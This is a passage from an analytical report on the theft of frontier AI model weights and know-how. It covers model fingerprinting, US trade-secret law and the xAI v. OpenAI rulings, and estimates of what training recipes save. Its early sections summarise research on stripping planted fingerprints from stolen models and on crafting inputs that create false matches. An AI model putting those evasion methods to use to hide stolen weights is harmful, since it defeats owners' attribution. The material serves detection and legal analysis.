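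A leak from the same period is a little closer to theft. In 2024 an anonymous user published a model called miqu-1-70b, and the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model it had shared privately with early customers. But that file was also available to everyone, and nobody was selling it as a new product.

### How easily a thief could hide the fingerprint

A competitor with a stolen model would have good reason to look for fingerprints and remove them. Nasery and colleagues assumed that a dishonest company had the weights and sold access to the model, and that it knew how the owner's fingerprinting scheme worked but not its secret phrases or keys. They tried to defeat ten output-based schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. For eight of the schemes, all of the owner's test queries failed, and for the other two, 94 and 65 per cent failed.

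An owner could do better with an unpublished scheme, or with several schemes at once. EverTracer and KinGuard were not among the ten schemes, but that does not show that either would survive. The EverTracer paper acknowledges that there is no known systematic study of attempts to erase memorised text to avoid detection.

Weight-based fingerprints have held up much better. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model to escape their test, its distance from the original stayed below 17, well within the threshold of 24 for a match, even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. Simpler fingerprints are more fragile. He and colleagues reduced the similarity between two related models to 0.891, just below the 0.9 threshold from their larger experiment, while one standard measure of the model's error rose by only 3 per cent. An examiner could use several weight-based tests, since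 a change that defeats one may not defeat the others.

A legitimate competitor that tried to hide the fingerprint would also risk being exposed by its own staff and records. It would need engineers to disguise the model and keep the disguise working through each update. Any of them could later become a witness, and their code and messages would be hard to explain.

### False accusations

Some tests can make unrelated models look alike, particularly if the accuser chooses the inputs. Zhang and colleagues used REEF, an earlier method that compares models' internal activity, to compare Llama 2 with seven unrelated models. The similarity scores were about 0.2 on one set of questions and 0.6 to 0.68 on another. They also searched for inputs that would make HuRef, a second method, match Llama 2 with an unrelated Qwen model, and raised the similarity from 28 to 95 per cent without changing either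 model. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but other results also suggest that REEF's reliability depends on the test. It identified every model correctly in Xu and Sheng's comparison of 48 cases, but only 89 per cent in Zhang and Goldstein's.

Similar answers are even weaker evidence that two models share weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A firm may also have trained its model on a rival model's output, which can make the two sound alike even if they share no weights. Nasery and colleagues point out that tests based on writing style can choose only among a fixed set of known models, so they may mislabel a new one.

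Two companies' models can have genuinely matching weights even if neither copied the other, because both may have started from the same open-weight model. Zhang and Goldstein's method can establish that three models share an origin, but it can't yet determine which two are closest or what their common ancestor looked like. The accuser would need dated copies of its own model from different stages of training to show that the suspect model descended from its private work.

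### What an accuser could show

A frontier lab that suspects a competitor's new service runs on its stolen model can buy access and test the service with the model's secret phrases, planted facts and memorised passages. If several tests give clear positive results, and the lab fixed the tests and thresholds beforehand, it has good evidence that the service depends on its model in some way. The lab can strengthen the case by running the same tests on other companies' models, which should fail them.

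The lab would still have to rule out an innocent or less serious explanation. The competitor might be forwarding its customers' requests to the lab's paid service. Every fingerprint would then appear in the answers even though the competitor had no copy of the weights. The lab could check this by sending the competitor an unusual request and searching its own logs for it.

A lab could conclude much less from a negative result, because fine-tuning might have removed the fingerprint or the competitor might be blocking the tests. A lab that had planted no fingerprint would be in a weaker position, because its only evidence would be similarities in behaviour and whatever it could extract from the competitor's model using its own training records.

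To show that the competitor holds a copy, an expert would need to compare the two sets of weights. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for this stage, and assume that a trusted third party gets temporary access to both models. A competitor is unlikely to agree to that, so the lab would probably need a court order. The expert could then use the most accurate tests and ask for training records. A company that had really trained its own model should have logs, intermediate copies and bills for the compute. Even a perfect match would not show who took the weights or how they reached the competitor.

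If the competitor used the copy only for its own research, there would be no service to test, and the first evidence would have to come from a witness or from traces of the theft.

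## How does the law treat stolen weights and borrowed know-how?

The argument's third premise is that a thief would face serious consequences if the stolen weights were recognized, and part of the fourth is that the use of know-how is harder to prove than the use of weights. Both depend largely on trade-secret law. The third premise is strong for a legitimate competitor in the United States, because a court could shut down a service built on stolen weights and award heavy damages. The claim about proof holds for ideas that employees remember, but it is much weaker for code and documents that they download.

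### What makes something a trade secret

The main US statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. It protects almost any business, scientific or technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and the information has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

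The weights of a closed model should meet both conditions. Customers receive only the model's output, so selling access does not disclose the weights. A cloud company can hold a copy without ending the secrecy if its contract requires confidentiality. Publishing the weights ends their secrecy, so the developer of an open-weight model no longer has a trade secret in them.

Know-how can also qualify as a trade secret. The statute protects information whether or not anyone has written it down, so a training recipe can qualify even if it exists only in an engineer's memory. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, listed many kinds of know-how when it sued OpenAI in 2025. The list included Grok's source code and training processes, cooling designs for data centres, product roadmaps and suppliers' prices, according to trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler in Beck Reed Riden's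 *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

An owner must also tell the court what the secret is, in enough detail for the accused firm to respond. A lab whose weights have been stolen can point to a file, but a lab that has lost a training recipe has to separate its own discoveries from methods that other researchers have published or that any competent engineer would know. Tishler cites the law professor John Villasenor, who warns that a developer can't just claim whatever its algorithm is doing as its secret.

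### How the law applies to a firm serving a rival's weights

*Misappropriation* means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. It generally requires that the accused knew or had reason to know that something was wrong. Improper means of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery, espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

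A firm that hacked into a competitor's servers and copied the weights would have acquired them by improper means. If it then sold access to the model, it would also be using them. Either act is enough for liability. A firm that bought the file from a hacker would be liable if it knew or should have known where the file came from, and it would struggle to plead ignorance about a frontier model that no lab had offered for sale.

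A cloud company that already held the weights under contract would not need to break in, but it could still be liable for using them in ways the owner had not agreed to. The owner could also sue for breach of contract. Using the weights privately for research would be just as unlawful as selling the model, although the owner would be much less likely to find out.

Independent discovery, the usual defence when two firms have similar technology, would fail for stolen weights because an expert with access to both firms' weight files could rule out coincidence.

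Copyright is a less certain basis for a lawsuit than trade-secret law. US copyright law requires a human author, and an algorithm sets the numbers in a weights file. A lab could argue that its staff shaped the result by choosing the data and settings, or that the file is a computer program. Its opponent could reply that nobody made creative choices about the numbers, and that copyright doesn't protect a functional system. A lab can avoid the question by relying on trade-secret law, which doesn't require a human author.

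### What the firm could lose

Under the DTSA, a court can issue an *injunction*, an order to do or stop doing something, against actual or threatened misappropriation. The court could order the firm to withdraw the model and delete every copy, and perhaps to delete other models derived from it. Customers who had built products on the service would suddenly need a replacement, and for a company that depends on their trust, that disruption could cost more than the damages.

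The owner can recover its actual losses, plus any profit the thief made that is not already counted in those losses. A court may instead set a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top and order the thief to pay the owner's legal fees. If the losses and unjust profits came to $200 million, the thief could therefore owe $600 million plus fees.

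In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in extra damages for Motorola Solutions against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera had hired Motorola engineers who brought source code and thousands of confidential documents with them. Part of the compensation reflected the research costs that Hytera had avoided. Those costs would be large for a frontier model, but appeals courts disagree about when an owner can recover them.

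Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime. Prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the defendant knowingly took a secret, intended to benefit someone other than its owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. An individual faces up to ten years in prison for each count, and an organisation faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. Beck Reed Riden cites Xiaorong You, a chemist who received 14 years in 2022 for offences that included conspiracy to steal formulas for coatings. The government has also prosecuted AI engineers, including Linwei Ding, formerly of Google. Executives who planned to serve stolen weights would be asking their own engineers to risk prosecution.

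Delay weakens the legal threat. If a stolen model is only about four months ahead of what the thief could get for free, an injunction that takes a year would arrive after the commercial advantage had gone. Courts can act within days when the evidence is strong, as xAI's case against one of its own engineers shows, but a disputed case can take far longer. The thief would still owe damages for the period when it had the advantage. A firm planning to profit from the delay would therefore have to expect that the owner could prove little, or that a court in the firm's own country would not enforce the judgment.

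An accuser runs a smaller risk. The DTSA lets a court make an owner who sued in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees. Tishler says such awards are rare, and in 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California overturned one because a meritless claim was not enough by itself to justify it.

### What an employee can take to a new job

Employees may take their general skills to a competitor. A researcher who learned to debug large training runs at one lab can use that skill at the next, but is not allowed to use the first lab's secrets there, even from memory. People who have spent years on the same work may find it hard to tell their general skills from their employer's secrets.

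Employers in some US states can reduce this risk with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a rival for a time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids almost all such clauses, but confidentiality agreements remain enforceable.

California courts have also rejected the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, which lets employers in some other states argue that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a similar job. A state appeals court explained in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) that the doctrine would in effect impose a non-compete clause. Under the DTSA, a court similarly may not stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just on what the person knows.

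A new employer is not automatically responsible for what a recruit took before starting. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) that a plaintiff relying on the recruit's conduct must show that the recruit used the secrets within the scope of the new job and at least partly for the new employer's benefit. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the employer itself acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, or induced the recruit to take them. xAI made both arguments against OpenAI.

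### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li worked at xAI on post-training and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files on 25 July 2025. On the same day, he made the second of two share sales that together brought him about $7 million. OpenAI offered him a job three days later. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, xAI discovered the copying in a routine security review after he left, and it says in its complaint that he admitted to the copying in a handwritten document during meetings in mid-August.

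The FBI searched Li, his home, his car and his hotel room, and seized phones and computers. The next day xAI (2025) sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation, unlawful computer access and fraud.

Lin issued the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) on 2 September, five days after xAI filed the complaint. It required Li to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to two weeks so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI for any competitor or discuss the subject with OpenAI's staff or customers. Because the ban would end once the files were gone, it was not in effect a non-compete clause.

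Li invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination in response to many of xAI's questions. Beck Reed Riden reports that prosecutors had told Li he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Judge Lin allowed him to claim the right question by question but still required him to attend a deposition. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* reported that the civil case against Li was still active and that he denied wrongdoing.

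### The first dismissal of xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had recruited eight of its employees as part of a plan to obtain its secrets. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had given no plausible reason to think that OpenAI had acquired, used or even known about any of them.

At this stage, Lin had to assume that xAI's factual claims were true and decide only whether they made OpenAI's liability plausible. The table lists the claims about each employee and the problem with each, based on the tentative views Lin issued in January 2026 and the account of her later ruling in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

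| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why this did not implicate OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded the entire source code to a personal cloud account and revealed secrets in a recruiting presentation | No sign that OpenAI encouraged the upload or knew he was revealing secrets, and he never worked there |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and a recording of Musk to his own device about a month before starting at OpenAI | No sign that he used them at OpenAI |
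| A finance executive | Knew xAI's data-centre secrets and reacted angrily to questions about confidentiality | Neither knowledge nor hostility shows use |
| Two employees | Kept work chats and shared information from them with an unnamed third party | No sign that the information was a trade secret or that they shared it for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open an internal document about data centres | The attempt failed |
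| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | No specific wrongdoing alleged |

The strongest evidence concerned Li. Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, reports that an OpenAI recruiter contacted Li on the encrypted messaging app Signal and sent him a link to a cloud storage location. Four hours after Li downloaded the source code, the recruiter messaged him "nw!". xAI took this to mean "no way!", an excited reaction to the theft, while OpenAI said it meant "no worries". Lin found that even on xAI's reading, the message didn't show that the recruiter had requested or received any files. OpenAI also pointed out that the link led to a packet about employee benefits.

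Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. She wrote, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (quoted in Daily Journal, *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, 2026). She accepted that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees.

xAI's success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. After the restraining order, OpenAI withdrew his job offer, so xAI could not argue that he had used its code at OpenAI. Fraiture did start work there, but he said he had deleted the files first, and xAI had no specific evidence to the contrary.

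### The recruiting presentation and the final dismissal

xAI's revised complaint focused on the presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI had singled him out because it was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, had asked him to present a past project, and had arranged for him to meet the leaders of its teams in those areas. His slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, which methods had given the best results, and problems that xAI had found in its training. The first slide bore the words "confidential material".

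This is close to the know-how transfer the argument predicts. But on 15 June, Lin dismissed the case for good in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). She considered several ways of connecting OpenAI to the alleged secrets.

On inducement, she found that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to asking for trade secrets. If it did, she wrote, employers could face liability whenever they asked about a candidate's previous job. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI asked Li to describe proprietary methods.

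xAI also had not shown that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing its secrets. It had not filed the slides with its complaint or alleged that Li actually displayed them. An xAI engineer said the slides contained trade secrets, but that did not mean an OpenAI engineer would have recognised them. The confidentiality label did little to help xAI's case, because Li might have used the slides only as notes, and the interviewers might have thought the label referred to his promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process confidential. Even if they had understood that the information was xAI's, they might have thought it sensitive without realising it was a trade secret.

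Lin contrasted this with a 2019 case in which the biotechnology company Genentech accused JHL Biotech of receiving one of its technical reports. The report carried Genentech's name and was marked confidential and internal, and the person who supplied it had told the recipient not to show it to others.

xAI would have needed to show that OpenAI sought, disclosed or used the secret, because knowledge alone would not have been enough. Lin held that acquiring a secret under the DTSA requires active conduct, so passively hearing one in an interview does not count. Possessing a secret is not misappropriation either.

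This rule favors firms that recruit from competitors. If interviewers hear a secret they did not ask for, they break the law only when someone passes it on or uses it, and outsiders usually cannot see what a lab uses internally. However, the rule is one trial judge's reading of the statute, and other judges do not have to follow it. It would also do little for a firm with stolen weights. If the firm had not asked for the file, it might escape liability for receiving it, but not for loading it onto its servers and selling the output.

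Lin decided only that xAI had not alleged enough to proceed, so the ruling also leaves open whether Li shared xAI's secrets and what OpenAI learned.

### Proving use before a trial

A plaintiff usually gets the other side's internal records through *discovery*, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. To reach that stage, it must survive a motion to dismiss. xAI's lawyers argued that they could not be expected to have evidence of OpenAI's encouragement before discovery. xAI later asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before it sued.

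A lab that suspected a competitor of serving its weights could gather much of the evidence itself by testing the service for fingerprints of its model, and could attach the results to its complaint. A good match would make the allegation plausible enough for the case to reach discovery. The lab would have no equivalent test if it suspected the competitor of using its training recipe.

Tishler attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that nobody fully understands how large language models work, but who controls the records seems to matter more. An investigator can find copied code in the software that trained a model, or read a message in which an engineer proposes a former employer's method, without knowing how the model produces an answer. Once a court grants access to such material, the use of a recipe may be quite easy to show. It would be hardest to show if a new employee had suggested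 the method aloud and colleagues had then developed it in their own code.

### Cases that owners of know-how have won

Plaintiffs have sometimes used indirect evidence to show that a rival used their trade secrets. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying its source code to build a rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after the head of hardware left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

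Beck Reed Riden lists other outward signs that have helped plaintiffs. In a case brought by the software company Autodesk, a competitor's program had the same bugs as Autodesk's. In another, the accused firm filed patents on closely related technology after the alleged theft.

These signs would be harder to interpret in a dispute between frontier labs. AllRide's speed was suspicious because the company was new, but a large lab running thousands of experiments might improve quickly for many reasons. Rapid progress would be stronger evidence against a weak developer that suddenly matched the frontier labs, but only if it could not have done so by using an open-weight model.

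Hiring can also lead to an injunction in the AI industry. In April 2026 a federal judge in California granted one in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers, as Mealey's reported in *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). The order barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying confidential information that they had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring one of the plaintiff's employees. Recruiting people to obtain another company's secrets therefore remains legally risky, even after Lin's decision.

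Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI may test the limits further. Apple alleges misappropriation across OpenAI's organisation, not just by a few recruits. If Apple can support this with facts about OpenAI's own conduct, it will avoid the weakness that ended xAI's case. But the dispute concerns hardware. Experts can take a device apart and compare its components with the owner's designs, which they can't do with a training recipe.

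In several of these disputes, the plaintiff's best evidence was copied files. Because copying files leaves records, xAI could say what Li had uploaded and when, and it obtained a restraining order within days. It had far more trouble with what he had said in an interview. The law therefore favours taking know-how over weights only if the know-how arrives as conversation or memory, since investigators can trace a stolen repository of training code much as they would a weights file. A firm that wanted a recruit's knowledge without a lawsuit would give the same instruction as an honest employer and tell the recruit to bring no files.

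## What is a lab's know-how worth to a competitor?

The argument's fourth premise includes the claim that a rival firm has more to gain from a lab's know-how than from a copy of its model. This is plausible for a large firm that trains its own frontier models, because better methods make every training run cheaper until the firm would have found them anyway. The size of the saving is very uncertain. On a $1 billion run, an eight-month lead in methods could save between about $56 million and more than $900 million, depending on which estimate of progress is right. A firm that cannot afford large training runs would save far less.

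### What better methods save

Researchers measure *algorithmic progress* by the compute it saves at equal performance. If one lab needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score, and a later lab needs only 25, training has become four times as efficient. The later lab could instead use all 100 units to build a better model. Despite the name, the measure usually includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

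Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights, N, and the amount of text it trained on, D. They then let each weight and each piece of text count for more as methods improved:

effective N = N × exp(at), effective D = D × exp(bt)

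where t is time in years. They chose the rates a and b that best fitted the models' results on standard collections of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given result halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. Their central estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Most newer estimates are as high or higher. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with open-weight models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a gain of about threefold a year in running models. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an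 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times.

The highest estimates come from comparing models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about 10× a year from this method, but individual comparisons ranged from 2× to 400× and the researchers considered the method unreliable. The 60× estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from a similar calculation.

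Much of the past gain may have come from a few ideas that are now widely known. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without individual improvements. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and together they gave less than tenfold. Two other changes helped more as compute grew. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. The researchers extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that these two changes accounted for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they could reconstruct.

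In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates from this research that the gains that did not depend on scale came to only about 2.6 times over the whole period, or 9 per cent a year. That is probably too low for current labs. The experiments did not measure improvements in data or post-training, and the researchers extrapolated from small models to training runs about 100,000 times larger. But the figure is a useful low estimate for a rival that already has the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

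### An illustrative saving

Suppose a competitor is about to spend $1 billion on the compute for a training run and obtains a recipe eight months ahead of its own. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the competitor can build the same model for $500 million. More generally, if methods become r times as efficient each year and the recipe is m months ahead, then

saving = cost of the run × (1 − r^(−m/12))

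The table applies this to the $1 billion run.

| Gain in efficiency per year | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times (lower case) | $14 million | $28 million | $56 million |
| 2 times | $109 million | $206 million | $370 million |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | $159 million | $293 million | $500 million |
| 10 times | $319 million | $536 million | $785 million |
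| 50 times | $479 million | $729 million | $926 million |

The stolen recipe would also make later runs cheaper, but by less if the competitor's own researchers would have made progress without the theft. Four months later they would have been halfway to matching the recipe, so on the eight-month trend it would cut the cost of another run by 29 per cent rather than 50. That run would probably be larger, however. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the second run would cost $1.5 billion without the recipe, and the recipe would save about $440 million. After eight months the advantage would be gone, unless the researchers had used the time to improve on the stolen recipe.

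These figures treat the industry's average progress as if it were one lab's private lead. Much of that progress is public, so a lab whose models are eight months ahead may have a much smaller lead in secret methods. The estimates also tend to assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. The Epoch AI post calls that assumption clearly false, though its author made it in an earlier paper, and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

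### Secrets that fit in a few lines of code

Amodei gave no example or calculation to support his remark about "$100 million secrets". He made it while asking the US government to help protect AI companies from Chinese espionage, which gave him a reason to stress what they could lose. The sum is still believable, because a change that saves a tenth of the compute on a $1 billion training run is worth $100 million. Such a change might take only a few lines of code, as changes to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, often do. GPT-4's whole training run reportedly cost less than $100 million, so no secret could have saved that much on it.

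Chinchilla scaling is a good test of the remark because it takes only a sentence to explain: with a given amount of compute, a lab should train a smaller model on more text. Ho and colleagues calculated that this reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. That would save $500 million to $750 million on a $1 billion run.

But the labs best placed to use the secret already knew it. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. Those two companies would have gained nothing by stealing them from DeepMind, but a well-funded firm that didn't know them could have saved a great deal.

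### What a firm needs to use a recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stolen insight as a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own infrastructure. Stolen weights give the thief a single model, which soon becomes outdated. A firm that expects to keep training models should therefore value a good training recipe more than stolen weights, even though it cannot sell the recipe to customers immediately.

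Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have the compute, data and engineers needed to use a recipe. A small company might not, but it could sell the recipe to someone who does.

RAND's example of RLHF shows how much these resources matter. Researchers published the core method in 2017, two years before OpenAI released GPT-2. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 and became important only at the scale of GPT-4. A thief who took the method before publication would have had to wait for larger models to get much use from it, and by then it was public.

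A recipe may also save less in a new setting. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested separately, the total gain was 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. A competitor may already have a different trick that removes the same waste. Its engineers may also have to adapt the recipe to different chips and training software, then retest it. These problems are smaller for a simple idea such as Chinchilla scaling than for a long set of instructions written for one lab's machines.

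### How long a secret lasts

A secret recipe loses its value when a better method replaces it or when competitors discover it for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can take weeks for some insights and years for others, but there is little systematic evidence about how often each happens.

Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023 and released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, with an account of its training, in January 2025. A competitor that stole OpenAI's method in November 2023 could have had it ten months before o1's release showed that the approach worked, and about 14 months before a comparable method was freely available.

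Buck, a safety researcher outside the AI labs, guesses that working inside one would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He was asking about information that helps make AI safe, and he already hears a good deal from friends at the labs, so a commercial rival might gain more. He also doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less compute and on worse data. Those models may be close partly because of distillation, or training on the outputs of another model. As Buck and Anders acknowledge, the gap between the models may then understate the gap in methods.

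Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic releasing Opus 4.6, and that many users saw GLM-5 as a cheaper alternative. Such a model takes more than a week to build, so Z.ai must have been developing its methods at the same time as Anthropic and would have had little use for a secret stolen on release day.

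Short leads also weaken the largest claim about the value of secrets. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets could easily be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He assumed that efficiency would improve about threefold a year and that American labs would be years ahead. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years of secret progress, and a hundredfold advantage takes about four. An eight-month lead would give only about a twofold advantage. He expected the gap to widen as labs stopped publishing, but in 2026 researchers still measured the gap between the best open and closed models in months.

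### What a rival would do with data practices

Data practices may be worth more than clever algorithms. The Epoch AI post compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If training efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. The post attributes much of the gain to data, including heavier filtering, better mixtures and synthetic text that targets the tasks a model should do well.

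The labs' spending fits this explanation. According to the post, Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Part of the money buys reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring.

A competitor that learned a lab's data practices could act on them quickly. It could copy the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary text, and apply the filters that worked. It could buy the kinds of practice task that produced the largest gains and stop paying for those that produced none. Most of this would transfer between firms, because a good data mixture depends less on a lab's chips than training software does.

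Buck thinks data mixtures are not very important secrets, although he is mainly interested in what they reveal about safety. He observes that developers of open-weight models often keep their data mixtures private while releasing the weights. This suggests that the developers consider the mixture more useful to competitors than the finished model, or at least that they see less benefit in publishing it. They may also keep it private because of legal worries about the sources of the data.

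### What a rival would do with a roadmap

A competitor that knows a lab's roadmap can decide where to put its researchers before the results are public. In late 2023, for example, a competitor that knew only that OpenAI was betting on reasoning models could have started its own programme ten months earlier than one that waited for o1.

Early knowledge of a competitor's plans for computing capacity is useful because firms cannot respond to them quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A firm that learned of a competitor's order early could reserve chips, land and power before prices rose, or decide that it did not need to match the expansion. Product plans go out of date sooner. A launch date helps a rival time its own announcement or price cut, but is worthless after the launch.

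Records of failed experiments belong with the roadmap because they show which paths a lab has abandoned. They are particularly useful when a method's value depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run but improves it a thousandfold in a very large one. A lab would have to test the method at many sizes to find this out. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. A rival that knew the results could skip the tests and avoid methods that don't hold up at scale.

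These tests are expensive. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring in China, puts the compute for one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million). Avoiding ten such experiments could save a competitor up to about $140 million and months of work. It would still want to repeat some of them, since a method that failed with one lab's data might work with the competitor's.

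A possible example of a valuable negative result comes from Buck, who believes that OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce huge gains. A competitor that stole this knowledge could have put some of its compute into other work. No distinctive product would have been evidence of the theft, because skipping an experiment looks the same to outsiders whatever the reason.

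### What firms pay for people

What firms offer researchers is the most visible sign of how much they think know-how is worth. In mid-2025 Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence lab. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers of more than $100 million for the first year and, citing *Wired*, packages of up to $300 million over four years. A *Washington Post* story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer* (Shibu, 2025) describes an even larger offer, which the researcher refused. By comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company received $17.1 million in 2024.

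Some of these figures are doubtful. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the reports of $300 million packages false and said the company's pay had been "misrepresented all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The amount a researcher is eventually paid may also differ from the offer, because a package spread over several years usually depends on the researcher staying and on the share price.

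Firms also obtain whole teams by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its leading staff without buying the company. Sanders and Schneier (2026) say in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that technology companies are spending billions on such deals. In July 2025 Google reportedly agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. The licence allows the hiring firm to use the start-up's secrets lawfully, which hiring its staff alone would not.

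Paying for people does not secure their knowledge for long. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, through a similar deal with his start-up, Character.AI. He then helped lead its Gemini models. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, and in the same week John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*.

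Recruiters in China are unusually open about buying know-how. 智能涌现 describes large firms as competing for the "recipes" that researchers carry, including model sizes, data proportions and training routes. It credits ByteDance's rapid progress in image and video models to Zhou Chang, who moved there from Alibaba in 2024 for a package in the tens of millions of yuan. The report says such moves spread the recipes, so that no firm stays ahead for long and models improve across the industry.

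Hiring several people from one team can transfer more know-how than hiring one star. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) reports that nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, ByteDance's foundation-model group, in a year. About 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Tech星球 says the recruits filled gaps in Tencent's training engineering and visual infrastructure, though they may have done so with general skills alone rather than know-how from Seed.

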